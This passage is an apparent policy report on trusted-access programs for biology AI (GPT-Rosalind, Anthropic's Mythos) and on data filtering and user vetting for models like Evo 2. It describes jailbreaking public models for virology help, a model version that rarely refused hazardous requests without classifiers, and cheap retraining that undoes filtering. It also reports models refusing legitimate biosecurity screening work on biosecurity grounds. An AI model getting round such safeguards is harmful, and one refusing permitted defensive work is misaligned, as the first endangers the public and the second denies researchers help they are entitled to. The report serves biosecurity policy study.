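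The design also requires the company to monitor its users. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days by default to check for misuse, and OpenAI doesn't automatically let trusted users opt out of data storage. A security team investigating a break-in at a bank may be reluctant to leave the details on another company's servers. Anthropic exempts some customers and is building a system that would keep the records on a customer's own infrastructure. A filtered model needs less supervision because its protection doesn't depend on detecting misuse.

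Safeguards also have to improve as the model does. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin because of its greater hacking ability, accepting that the classifiers would block some harmless work. Unless classifiers become more precise at the same pace, they will block more unvetted defenders with each stronger public model.

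## Life-science programs and specialist biology models

OpenAI and Anthropic also run trusted access programs for biologists. OpenAI has trained a separate biology model, GPT-Rosalind, on extra material. Anthropic instead gives approved life scientists Mythos, which has the same weights as the public model Fable but lacks its biology safeguards.

### From special access to GPT-Rosalind

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology, the rating below Critical, so it turned on stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page acknowledged that the company's standard safeguards could create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. To reduce this friction, the program, OpenAI's first for biology, gave selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects while still blocking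 anything associated with weapons. An institution needed a service agreement with OpenAI and had to ask its account representative for an application, which probably ruled out most small laboratories.

That program only loosened the safeguards, but GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, also had specialist training. According to the news report *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM*, OpenAI trained it on 50 of the most common biology workflows and on how to use the major public databases. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life-science products, said it was meant to help researchers with datasets too large for one person to take in and with subfields that have their own techniques and jargon. Neither problem has much to do with dangerous knowledge. A geneticist might find, for example, that the gene she studies is active in brain cells and need to understand the neurobiology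 literature.

The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that only qualified US business customers could use the model at launch. Everyone else could get a free plugin connecting OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 public databases and tools. In September, OpenAI ended the trial phase and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI has since added a sponsored plan for academic laboratories.

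### How OpenAI trained and tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, describes the second generation of the model. OpenAI further trained GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time, on material meant to improve useful life-science skills. It also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. Outside biology, the model has roughly the same abilities as GPT-5.5 and got the same safety training.

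The extra training produced a modest gain on Labwork Bench, which tests whether a model can predict how a change to a real laboratory procedure will affect the result. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI designed the test itself, but the test used private data, so neither model could have memorized the answers.

OpenAI also ran six tests of abilities that could help someone cause harm:

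| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the serious error in a published laboratory procedure and correct it (108 questions) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for 52 unpublished procedures that scientists have used themselves, with three questions on each |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on facts that people usually learn only by working in the field |
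| Virology troubleshooting | Work out why a virology experiment failed, when more than one answer may be right |
| Protein binding | Pick the one protein out of five similar designs that really attaches to its target |
| DNA design | Write DNA sequences that gene-regulating proteins bind tightly, and beat a free design program |

Random guessing would score 20% on the protein test, and OpenAI set 50% as the level at which it would start to worry. It reasoned that errors compound over the steps of a biological project. A five-step project succeeds about 3% of the time if each step works half the time, but 59% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. OpenAI therefore expects the danger to rise sharply once a model becomes fairly reliable at each step.

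GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology troubleshooting. On DNA design it fell well short of OpenAI's threshold of beating the free program 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model that uses about ten times as much computing per answer, did better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology and on questions about creating biological threats. OpenAI had expected this, because it hadn't specifically trained GPT-Rosalind on either subject. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High but not Critical, the same as GPT-5.5.

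### A permissive model with specialist training

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is best described as a permissive model with extra specialist training. Its weights surely hold some biology knowledge that the public model, GPT-5.5, lacks. But this extra knowledge seems to be mostly useful and low-risk, and the restricted model was, if anything, weaker than GPT-5.5 on virology.

So a stranger who jailbroke GPT-5.5 could probably have got about as much help with viruses as an approved scientist got from GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The approved scientist gained fewer refusals and better help with general laboratory work. This is valuable to someone like the Lassa researcher, whose chatbots had the relevant knowledge but withheld it. The comparison provides little evidence about the lost-knowledge objection, because OpenAI's general model hadn't lost the knowledge.

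Refusals and classifiers also seem to be what keeps the public from the more dangerous answers of OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization with early access to the model, found it highly capable in biology (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The versions it tested had the same weights and differed only in their safeguards.

GPT-Rosalind is relevant to the branching recipe because O'Brien's restricted model would also be a copy of a general model that gets more biology text and its own post-training. OpenAI has maintained a separate biology model through several generations and sells access to it, which suggests that at least one large company finds the duplicated cost bearable. If OpenAI ever filtered virology out of its public models, it could presumably add the removed text at the same stage. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 doesn't show how well that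 would work, since its extra training left out virology.

OpenAI appears to have started from the finished GPT-5.5, whereas O'Brien would split the model before post-training. Starting later avoids repeating all of the post-training, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 seems to have kept its abilities outside biology. A company adding back a large body of filtered-out text might find it harder to preserve those abilities, because it would have to change the weights much more.

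OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) followed on October 30. OpenAI kept the laboratory-procedure and virology tests but replaced the protein-binding and DNA-design tests with four others. One concerns the protein shell of AAV, a virus that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells, and another concerns how coronaviruses enter cells through ACE2, the human protein to which the COVID-19 virus attaches. Vaccine designers and attackers both ask how a change to a virus alters what it does, and tests like these come closer to that question. The June virology findings are for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and may not hold for its successor.

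### What approved organizations can do

To get access to GPT-Rosalind, an organization must show OpenAI that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has a credible use for the model, and can oversee the work and control access safely. OpenAI also runs business and compliance checks on applicants outside government. An approved organization decides which of its staff have a legitimate need for the model. It must limit access to those people, guard against misuse by its own staff, and remove access when someone no longer needs it.

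Scientists at an approved organization can ask for advanced help with experiments, data analysis, computational biology and specialized tools. The 5.5 version still refused two kinds of request: malicious ones that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and the hacking requests that GPT-5.5 also refused, such as those to steal passwords or deploy malware.

OpenAI chose not to run automated monitors that block GPT-Rosalind-5.5's answers as the model produces them. Classifiers still scan for misuse, but the company acts on the results afterwards. It may send the activity to a specialist for review, question the customer, or restrict or end the customer's access. Fable's classifiers, by contrast, can stop a request before the user gets a reply.

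This is an improvement for working virologists, because false alarms no longer interrupt their experiments. But if a dishonest employee gets a dangerous request past the model's own refusals, they will already have the answer when OpenAI notices.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that those refusals aren't always reliable. With the outside classifiers switched off, earlier OpenAI models had usually refused one kind of hazardous request, but an early version of Astra rarely did. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers were masking a fault in the model's training. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a different model and may never have had this fault. But a program without real-time blocking has nothing to catch such a fault, so approving the right people becomes more important.

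Organizations that don't need the specialist model can apply for a second tier, which covers OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the contract. Approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public-health work, biosafety and supervised teaching, but a customer may do only what it described in its application. It must tell OpenAI if its circumstances change.

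Most of the contract concerns people inside the customer's organization. The customer confirms that it has ways for staff to report misconduct, reviews who has access, runs background checks where appropriate, and has named someone to watch for insider threats. It must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. The customer must also cover third-party claims if somebody misuses its login details, unless it is a government customer and the law forbids it from agreeing to this.

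Under these terms, the customer does much of the daily supervision. This is sensible in one respect, because a laboratory director is better placed than OpenAI to notice that a colleague's questions are unrelated to her project. A large drug company will already have most of these controls, but a university group of six people may have to rely on its university's.

### Rosalind Biodefense

On May 29, 2026, OpenAI started a program specifically for defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two parts. OpenAI sponsors GPT-Rosalind for outside teams that build tools against biological threats, and it opened the model to selected agencies of the US government and its allies. The announcement names three institutions and describes their work or plans:

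- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center, is combining AI with supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to design and evaluate treatments and vaccines for new threats.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a system that screens altered enzymes, both to develop treatments and to understand emerging biological threats.
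- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to speed up vaccines against epidemic diseases, including Ebola.

CEPI had an urgent reason to take part. The World Health Organization had declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a public health emergency twelve days earlier, and no licensed vaccine existed for the Bundibugyo strain responsible, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026). A vaccine group in that position needs detailed answers about how a dangerous virus works, and it can't spend weeks trying to get past a chatbot's refusals.

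The sponsored teams can be academic, nonprofit or government-affiliated groups or smaller companies, and can apply from any country. On its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* page, OpenAI asks them to explain the problem, why AI would help, what success would look like, how they will work responsibly and how they will share their results. It gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing. Open sharing suits a disease-surveillance tool but is harder to reconcile with a program that restricts its model because some of the answers are dangerous, so OpenAI will need to read the biosecurity part of each application closely.

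Much of the work that OpenAI wants to sponsor needs little hazardous knowledge, including epidemiological modeling, early detection of outbreaks, and non-pharmaceutical interventions such as masks and ventilation. A public model could probably help with most of this work, and free access may matter more to these teams than fewer refusals. Researchers on the vaccine and threat-assessment projects, however, are likely to ask questions that public safeguards block.

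When OpenAI made the announcement, Livermore had already begun its work and the Applied Physics Laboratory was still planning its own. Livermore's Shankar Sundaram said his laboratory was "examining how advanced AI tools can help scientists" interpret data and choose better candidates. The announcement is good evidence that serious biodefense institutions want such a model, but it does not show that the model has yet helped them produce a vaccine or a treatment.

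OpenAI also set the terms of government access largely by itself. Buntz points out that a little over a week earlier, President Trump had postponed an executive order that would have had the government review the most powerful models before release. OpenAI told Buntz that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies. No common standard determined which agencies should get the model or what checks they should pass.

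### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic opened its Life Sciences Verification Program in beta in September 2026, for organizations whose work triggers Fable's biology safeguards. The program is now one way to get access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November for security work and biomedical research. Companies doing general office or software work can't get the model this way, and Anthropic directs them to Fable or Opus instead.

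Approved users pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, the same as the public pays for Fable 5.2. Poorly funded laboratories can afford this more easily than the premium Greenblatt and Shlegeris had suggested, but Anthropic has to recover the cost of vetting users some other way.

A Chinese press report on the program describes two kinds of approval. A standard grant covers a team and comes up for renewal every year. A high-risk grant covers a single project for six months at a time. It lifts the blocks on life-science questions, and Anthropic relies on monitoring afterward to catch misuse.

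If that account is accurate, the high-risk grant gives Anthropic some evidence of what a scientist intends, which an ordinary credential doesn't. Applicants have to state a project's purpose, so a reviewer can compare the questions a team asks with the work it described. For example, a reviewer could ask a group approved to develop a Lassa vaccine why it had begun asking about influenza. The grant's short term also limits how long an approval can outlast the work that justified it, but it means scientists have to justify their access again twice a year.

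The US government has also affected who can use Mythos. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved US organizations after the Trump administration lifted its export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is a serious limitation in biology because many outbreaks start in other countries, and the Lassa researcher, for example, was answering a call from Nigeria.

Anthropic has also tried to reduce the number of people who need the program. It has reportedly cut its safeguards' false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions by 85%. Better classifiers help nursing students and family doctors, who shouldn't have to apply for a credential. They help vaccine researchers less, because a question about surface proteins may be one that Anthropic intends to restrict.

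### What approved scientists gain from Mythos

In one of its own tests, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, the model behind the safeguards, design 12 binders, which are molecules that attach to a chosen protein and can form the basis of a drug. Half of them worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project, according to *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026).

The result is unlikely to be luck, even with only 12 designs. If each design had a 15% chance of working, at least six of the 12 would work in only about one of every 200 such tests. The comparison with a typical project is less exact because some proteins are much easier to bind than others. One test can't show whether the model would do as well on a difficult protein.

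It is also unclear how much of this ability the safeguards keep from the public. Designing a drug molecule is ordinary biomedical work, and Fable might have helped with some or all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* likewise reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the models bind to five targets. On Anthropic's test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored less than one point below Mythos 5.2. Approval probably benefits mainly the few scientists whose daily questions set off the safeguards, so an average over all of science would hide the benefit.

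Anthropic also has to worry about some of those scientists. In September 2026 it described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company blocked them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Gounder, a doctor who writes about public health, stresses that no law required Anthropic to do so.

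Research that could support a weapon isn't the same as a weapons program, and some dual-use research has a legitimate purpose. Still, the cases involved trained scientists, not the amateurs whom Greenblatt and Shlegeris had in mind. That is a good reason for a company to keep monitoring scientists after approving them.

### How the terms differ

The table compares the main terms of OpenAI's two tiers and Anthropic's two grants. Anthropic's terms come from the Chinese press report, except for the 30-day storage of requests, which is Anthropic's general rule for Mythos.

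| | Unit of approval | Duration | Monitoring | Remaining limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary models | Organization, for the uses in its application | No fixed renewal date; OpenAI can suspend access | Customer names an overseer and reports misuse within 24 hours | Only the approved uses |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Organization, which selects its users | No fixed renewal date; OpenAI can revoke access | Classifiers and later review, without real-time blocking | Refuses help with biological weapons and malicious hacking |
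| Anthropic, standard grant | Team | One year, renewable | Anthropic stores requests for 30 days by default | Apparently keeps some life-science blocks |
| Anthropic, high-risk grant | Project | Six months, renewable | Relies mainly on monitoring after the answer | Lifts the life-science blocks |

For their most permissive access, both companies now mainly vet the user rather than each answer. They give approved scientists the answers and look for misuse afterward. Like Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan, this works best against an attacker who needs many answers, but a trained virologist may need help with only one or two difficult steps.

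The programs differ more in what an approval covers. OpenAI approves an institution and leaves it to supervise its own people, while Anthropic's high-risk grant reportedly applies to one piece of work. The narrower approval limits what a dishonest scientist can do, but it could also delay urgent legitimate work. A vaccine team that has to switch to a new virus within days would apparently need a new grant. Under OpenAI's contract, the same team could start at once if its original application had been broad enough to cover the new virus.

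## Biological design models and controlled pathogen data

OpenAI and Anthropic can vet biologists because their models run on the companies' own servers. But biologists also use many AI models that work directly with genetic or protein sequences, and anyone can download them. To vet the users of such a model, somebody has to either host it instead of publishing it or control the data that would make it dangerous. Researchers published a detailed proposal for each approach in early 2026.

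### Models that learn from DNA and proteins

A genomic language model learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2, for example, learns by predicting the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters of DNA. Protein models learn from chains of amino acids, the units that make up proteins. To predict well, a model must learn patterns that evolution has left in the sequences. Biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful, or to write new sequences, which they can test in a laboratory.

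The main worry about a biological design model is that it could help a skilled person design a more dangerous virus. It can't guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure, and its output means little to someone without training in biology. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, distinguishes the concern about skilled users from worries about the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

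Biological design models are hard to safeguard. A chatbot can learn to refuse a request because the wording usually shows what the user wants, but a DNA sequence doesn't show this. Developers who want some protection therefore tend to filter the training data, though most add no safeguards. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts the Evo models among only a handful of biological design tools that have any.

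Many of these models come from universities, which have strong reasons to publish the weights. Most scientific journals and many funders expect researchers to share their data and tools openly, according to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit. A hosted service needs computers, legal agreements and staff to check users for as long as it runs, and a research grant rarely pays for that. A University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees says in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that these committees took years to start giving credit for open-source software, and that most still wouldn't count a restricted release as a meaningful contribution.

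Companies have more choice. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through its servers, but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users. EvolutionaryScale hosts its protein model ESM3 and publishes a smaller version, ESM3-open, after removing viral and other dangerous sequences from the training data. The two ESM3 models resemble a filtered public model and a fuller hosted one, although commercial reasons probably influenced the arrangement too.

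### What Evo 2's makers left out

The Arc Institute in California built Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities and released it in February 2025. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the model was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life.

The makers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi, because they didn't want an openly shared model to spread the ability to design human viruses. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. This rule is easy to apply, but it covers far more than dangerous pathogens, including plant viruses and AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that this kind of exclusion sacrifices large amounts of data, while the most competitive AI models train on everything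 available.

The exclusion worked as intended. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that the model became worse at predicting human viruses and produced "effectively random" results when testers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses. The model's performance on phages did not decline in the same way. Of 285 phage designs that researchers tested, 16 multiplied and inhibited the target bacteria. Such phages could eventually help treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

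However, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that weakening a model's performance on viruses may also hold back the design of antigens, the parts of a virus that a vaccine shows to the immune system. Vaccine researchers need to design antigens quickly in an epidemic.

### How well the omission holds

Because Evo 2's weights are public, anyone with the skill and equipment can train it further on the missing viruses. Black and colleagues did this and tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. The original model did no better than chance (0.5 on their scale). The retrained one scored 0.59, although that virus was not in its training data. EVEscape, a specialized tool for this task, scored 0.8, so someone with this aim would gain little from retraining Evo 2.

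Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, compared Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. Further training raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be a perfect match. That brought Evo 2 close to ESM-2, a protein model whose makers hadn't filtered these viruses out of its training data. The team also found that Evo 2 held some information about the effects of viral mutations before it had trained on any of those viruses. A correlation of 0.164 is still weak, and Wei and colleagues don't think the model is readily exploitable for now.

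Neither team could tell how much the filter had originally weakened Evo 2, because nobody had trained an unfiltered version for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained their own protein models with and without viral proteins. Making the models larger improved their predictions about mutations, but the filtered models gained only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, while gaining just as much on other proteins. Most of the loss was in the retrovirus family, which includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the filter made almost no difference to these predictions. Filtering generally hurt predictions most for the viruses that the unfiltered models had learned best.

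Maiwald and colleagues then restored the lost performance almost completely. Computing for their largest model, which had 3 billion weights, cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. These figures exclude the work of finding the right data, but most of that data is already public. The team estimates that undoing the text filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had the text. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that general-purpose AI models can now help people remove such protections, so an attacker may need less skill than before.

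The low cost would also help defenders. A vaccine group could train the filtered model on the viral data it needs, in effect carrying out the last step of the branching recipe without the original developer's help. But anyone else could do the same as long as both the weights and the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to control access to either the models or the data.

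### NTI's framework: vetting the users of a tool

Carter and Butchello propose to control the models by sorting biological AI tools into four risk levels and matching the checks on users to both the tool's risk level and the kind of access. The framework requires less of people who use a tool through an API, because the host keeps control of the model.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
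|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of many organisms' sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of AAV that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

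Evo 2 seems closest to the level 2 example, although laboratories have since validated some of its phage designs. At that level, anyone could still use it through an API, but people would have to show who they were and where they worked to get the weights. People have already downloaded Evo 2 from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times, so a check introduced now would affect only later models.

The developer would approve users, or hand the job to a platform that hosts many tools and applies the same rules to all of them. Carter and Butchello prefer platforms for the higher levels, because a small laboratory with high staff turnover would struggle to keep checking people's projects over the years. A funder or research network could run a platform and would already know many of the applicants. They also argue that hosting can widen access, since many biologists lack the computers or programming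 skill to run a downloaded model. Some APIs let users fine-tune a model on their own data, which a vaccine team might well need.

The Virginia academic calls the report a great paper but worries that it will struggle to be adopted in university laboratories, where researchers build most of the latest models. Carter and Butchello had anticipated the problem of money, and want funders to pay for new platforms and offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. They also want platforms to give reviewers the full code, data and weights when a journal needs them. Neither measure would change what promotion committees reward. Funders could probably do more by making managed access a condition of grants for the riskiest tools, since researchers already follow funders' rules on sharing.

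### Biosecurity Data Levels: vetting the users of data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes controlling the data instead. Newly created data would be assigned to one of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from it. Nearly all biological data would stay at level 0.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
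|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and monitoring |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viral families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, in families likely to infect humans | Approved uses, in a secure environment |
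| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than known natural strains | Screened users, in a secure environment with the tightest monitoring |

Under this system, a developer who trained an open model on freely available data would automatically leave out the controlled data. Pannu told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists, so developers now have to guess which data are dangerous. An attacker who downloaded the model would also lack the controlled data to retrain it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore think controlling data could make it safer to publish models openly.

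Approved scientists could still train fuller models. At the top two levels, they would do so in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where researchers send their code to the data and staff check the results before anything leaves. OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records in England. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop researchers from taking the raw weights of their trained models. A vaccine researcher studying what antibodies recognize might find much of the new data at the top two levels, so she would have to work inside the system. Nobody has yet shown that such an environment can handle large AI training runs, and the authors expect it to need special computing clusters or help from big cloud companies.

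The authors want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. A scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a fixed deadline. The board would examine the most worrying experiments itself. Congress would also pay for a shared research environment that small laboratories could use.

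Much of this design responds to complaints about the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research. Its committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have little chance to appeal. The new system would guarantee scientists a quick decision and the right to appeal to a neutral body. It would also cover privately funded scientists, whom many existing US research rules leave out.

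### Objections to controlling data

The biggest gap is that the proposal covers only new data, so it wouldn't stop anyone from retraining Evo 2 on the viral genomes already online. Bloomfield and colleagues are mainly concerned with functional data, measurements that link a genetic change to a trait such as transmissibility. These are expensive to produce, and the authors assume that a model can't learn much about such traits from genomes alone. They admit that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and that the levels would need revising if larger models can do this broadly.

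The evidence on this point is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a particular viral family to do well on it, which supports controlling data. Wei and colleagues' findings count against it, since Evo 2 had picked up information about viruses it was not trained on. Maiwald and all the researchers behind the Black study also helped write the data proposal, so it would be useful for more outside groups to test the assumption.

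The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the Virginia academic argues that this exception would be hardest to use when it was most needed. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were already choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Data from experiments on how the virus attached to human cells might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, and a panel would have had to release it before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. This criticism seems fair, but the proposal could partly meet it by making the exception automatic for any new human virus and letting the board restore restrictions later.

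Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system of data controls can last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available in all of them. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't easily judge what a model might do without seeing the data behind it.

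In response to doubts about the size of the risk, Pannu argues that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do. She thinks it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes even without knowing when they might happen. The case for acting early is stronger for controlling data than for most other precautions, because nobody can take back a dataset once it is online.

### Adoption by late 2026

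Neither proposal seems to have become a general requirement. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on dangerous biological data, following a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios reported the endorsement as support for the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as support for data controls in general. They wrote the five levels to help design such controls. In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues still referred to the data measures as "proposed".

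Managed access has progressed further, mostly in individual projects. GISAID, a database of influenza and other viral genomes, was already asking users to register with an institutional email address. Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organization, set up tiered access to material from a study of whether AI-designed sequences could evade DNA order screening. CEPI, the vaccine funder that also takes part in Rosalind Biodefense, is building managed access into its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI system that combines data and tools from many sources. CEPI has not yet decided how to give responsible users everywhere what they need, and discussed the question with the World Health Organization's Africa office at a workshop in Nairobi in March.

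## Vetting users: checks, costs and errors

Anyone who offers a restricted model or controls the data behind it has to decide which applicants to trust. Marshall and colleagues observe that other fields already verify people through their institutions, but nobody has done this systematically for AI biosecurity. The best evidence on how well such checks work comes from two older systems. Companies that make DNA to order check customers who want sequences from dangerous pathogens. The US government's Federal Select Agent Program checks everyone who works with certain pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin.

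### What each check can establish

A thorough check covers the applicant's identity, employer, need for the model and planned project, and continues with monitoring and renewal after approval.

A passport and a live selfie show that a real, named person opened the account. According to Wybitul, commercial services can verify identity for less than $2 per user. These checks mainly deter misuse and give investigators a record if something goes wrong. But an attacker with no criminal record can pass with their own passport. Companies also compare names with government watchlists, which helps only if a government has already identified the attacker. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) report in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* that few countries publish a well-organized list. Shared names also cause false matches, especially those from non-Latin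 scripts.

Proof of employment connects the applicant to an organization that can supervise them. DNA companies usually look for a work email address and evidence that the institution does biology. OpenAI also asks biology applicants to show that they have authority to apply for their organization, since an employee with a genuine work address might be acting alone. Email checks can also count against legitimate researchers. DNA companies told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses, even when they work at well-known universities.

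Applicants usually show need with evidence of past work, such as publications, permits or professional certificates. Anthropic wants proof it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A small firm that tests security for clients can qualify for Red Team Access without a recognized accreditation, but it must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent contract, report or client reference. These requirements favor skilled people, so a malicious applicant who meets them is probably more capable than the amateurs the program keeps out.

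Reviewing the project is harder. When DNA companies ask how a customer will use a dangerous sequence, many customers write only "research purposes", according to Carter and colleagues. A longer answer helps only if the reviewer understands it. At a workshop held by the biosecurity organization IBBIS, a participant with a PhD in biomedical engineering tried to assess sequences from several organisms and came away with more sympathy for the people who screen orders. IBBIS's standard form therefore lets a biosafety officer at the customer's institution vouch for the work. The officer is much better placed to judge it, but many reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, and even a detailed approval won't list everyone who might contribute to a project.

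Security projects are easier to confirm in one respect, because the owner of a system either authorized a test or didn't. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but in most cases it has to take the team's word for this.

Approvals also become outdated as people change jobs and projects end. Under the Select Agent Program, a person's approval expires after three years unless the program renews it.

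### Costs and delays

Wybitul's $2 covers only the identity check. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026), two experts checked 41 researchers who had supposedly ordered hazardous sequences. They confirmed each researcher's employer, type of institution and email address, searched sanctions lists, and looked for relevant past work. This took an average of 15.6 minutes and cost $14.04 per customer. When an AI model gathered the information and a person made the decision, the cost fell to $1.18.

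The experts and the best AI system did about equally well, with 89.0% and 90.2% of their individual judgments correct. Each customer required several judgments and the team didn't evaluate the final decisions, so these figures don't show how often either would wrongly approve or reject an applicant. Typical mistakes included missing that a researcher had moved to another institution and failing to flag a personal email address because its owner was reputable.

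Safeguards hindered Acelas and colleagues in work meant to prevent biological attacks. They had to leave out several leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

Most of the expense comes from cases that public records can't settle. Acelas and colleagues cite an estimate of £73 to check the customer behind each flagged order, compared with £0.53 to check the sequence. Their costs don't include contacting customers for more documents. *AI to screen DNA orders*, a grant proposal (Acelas, 2025), says that a flagged order can take trained staff several hours, and cites a 2015 estimate that following up with customers took 87% of all screening time.

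An AI company could afford to vet users this way. Checking 10,000 applicants by hand at $14.04 each would cost about $140,000, and following up on a tenth of them at £73 each would add £73,000. The total is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to pretrain a leading model. Finding enough reviewers who understand virology or computer security may be harder than paying them.

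Delays can matter more to applicants. In 2024 the Select Agent Program considered 15 applications from new sites and approved seven. Twelve of the 15 had arrived in earlier years, including two in 2019. These applications take longer partly because inspectors have to visit the laboratory, which an AI company doesn't do. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is much shorter, but the company sets no target for its highest tier. Approval for Mythos through a cloud provider also needs about five more business days to take effect.

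Checks can delay even obviously legitimate users. In June 2025 NIST, the US government's standards agency, ordered DNA for tests that detect mpox and smallpox. The supplier flagged the smallpox sequence and required a further check on the agency. NIST then tried other suppliers and found that their procedures differed.

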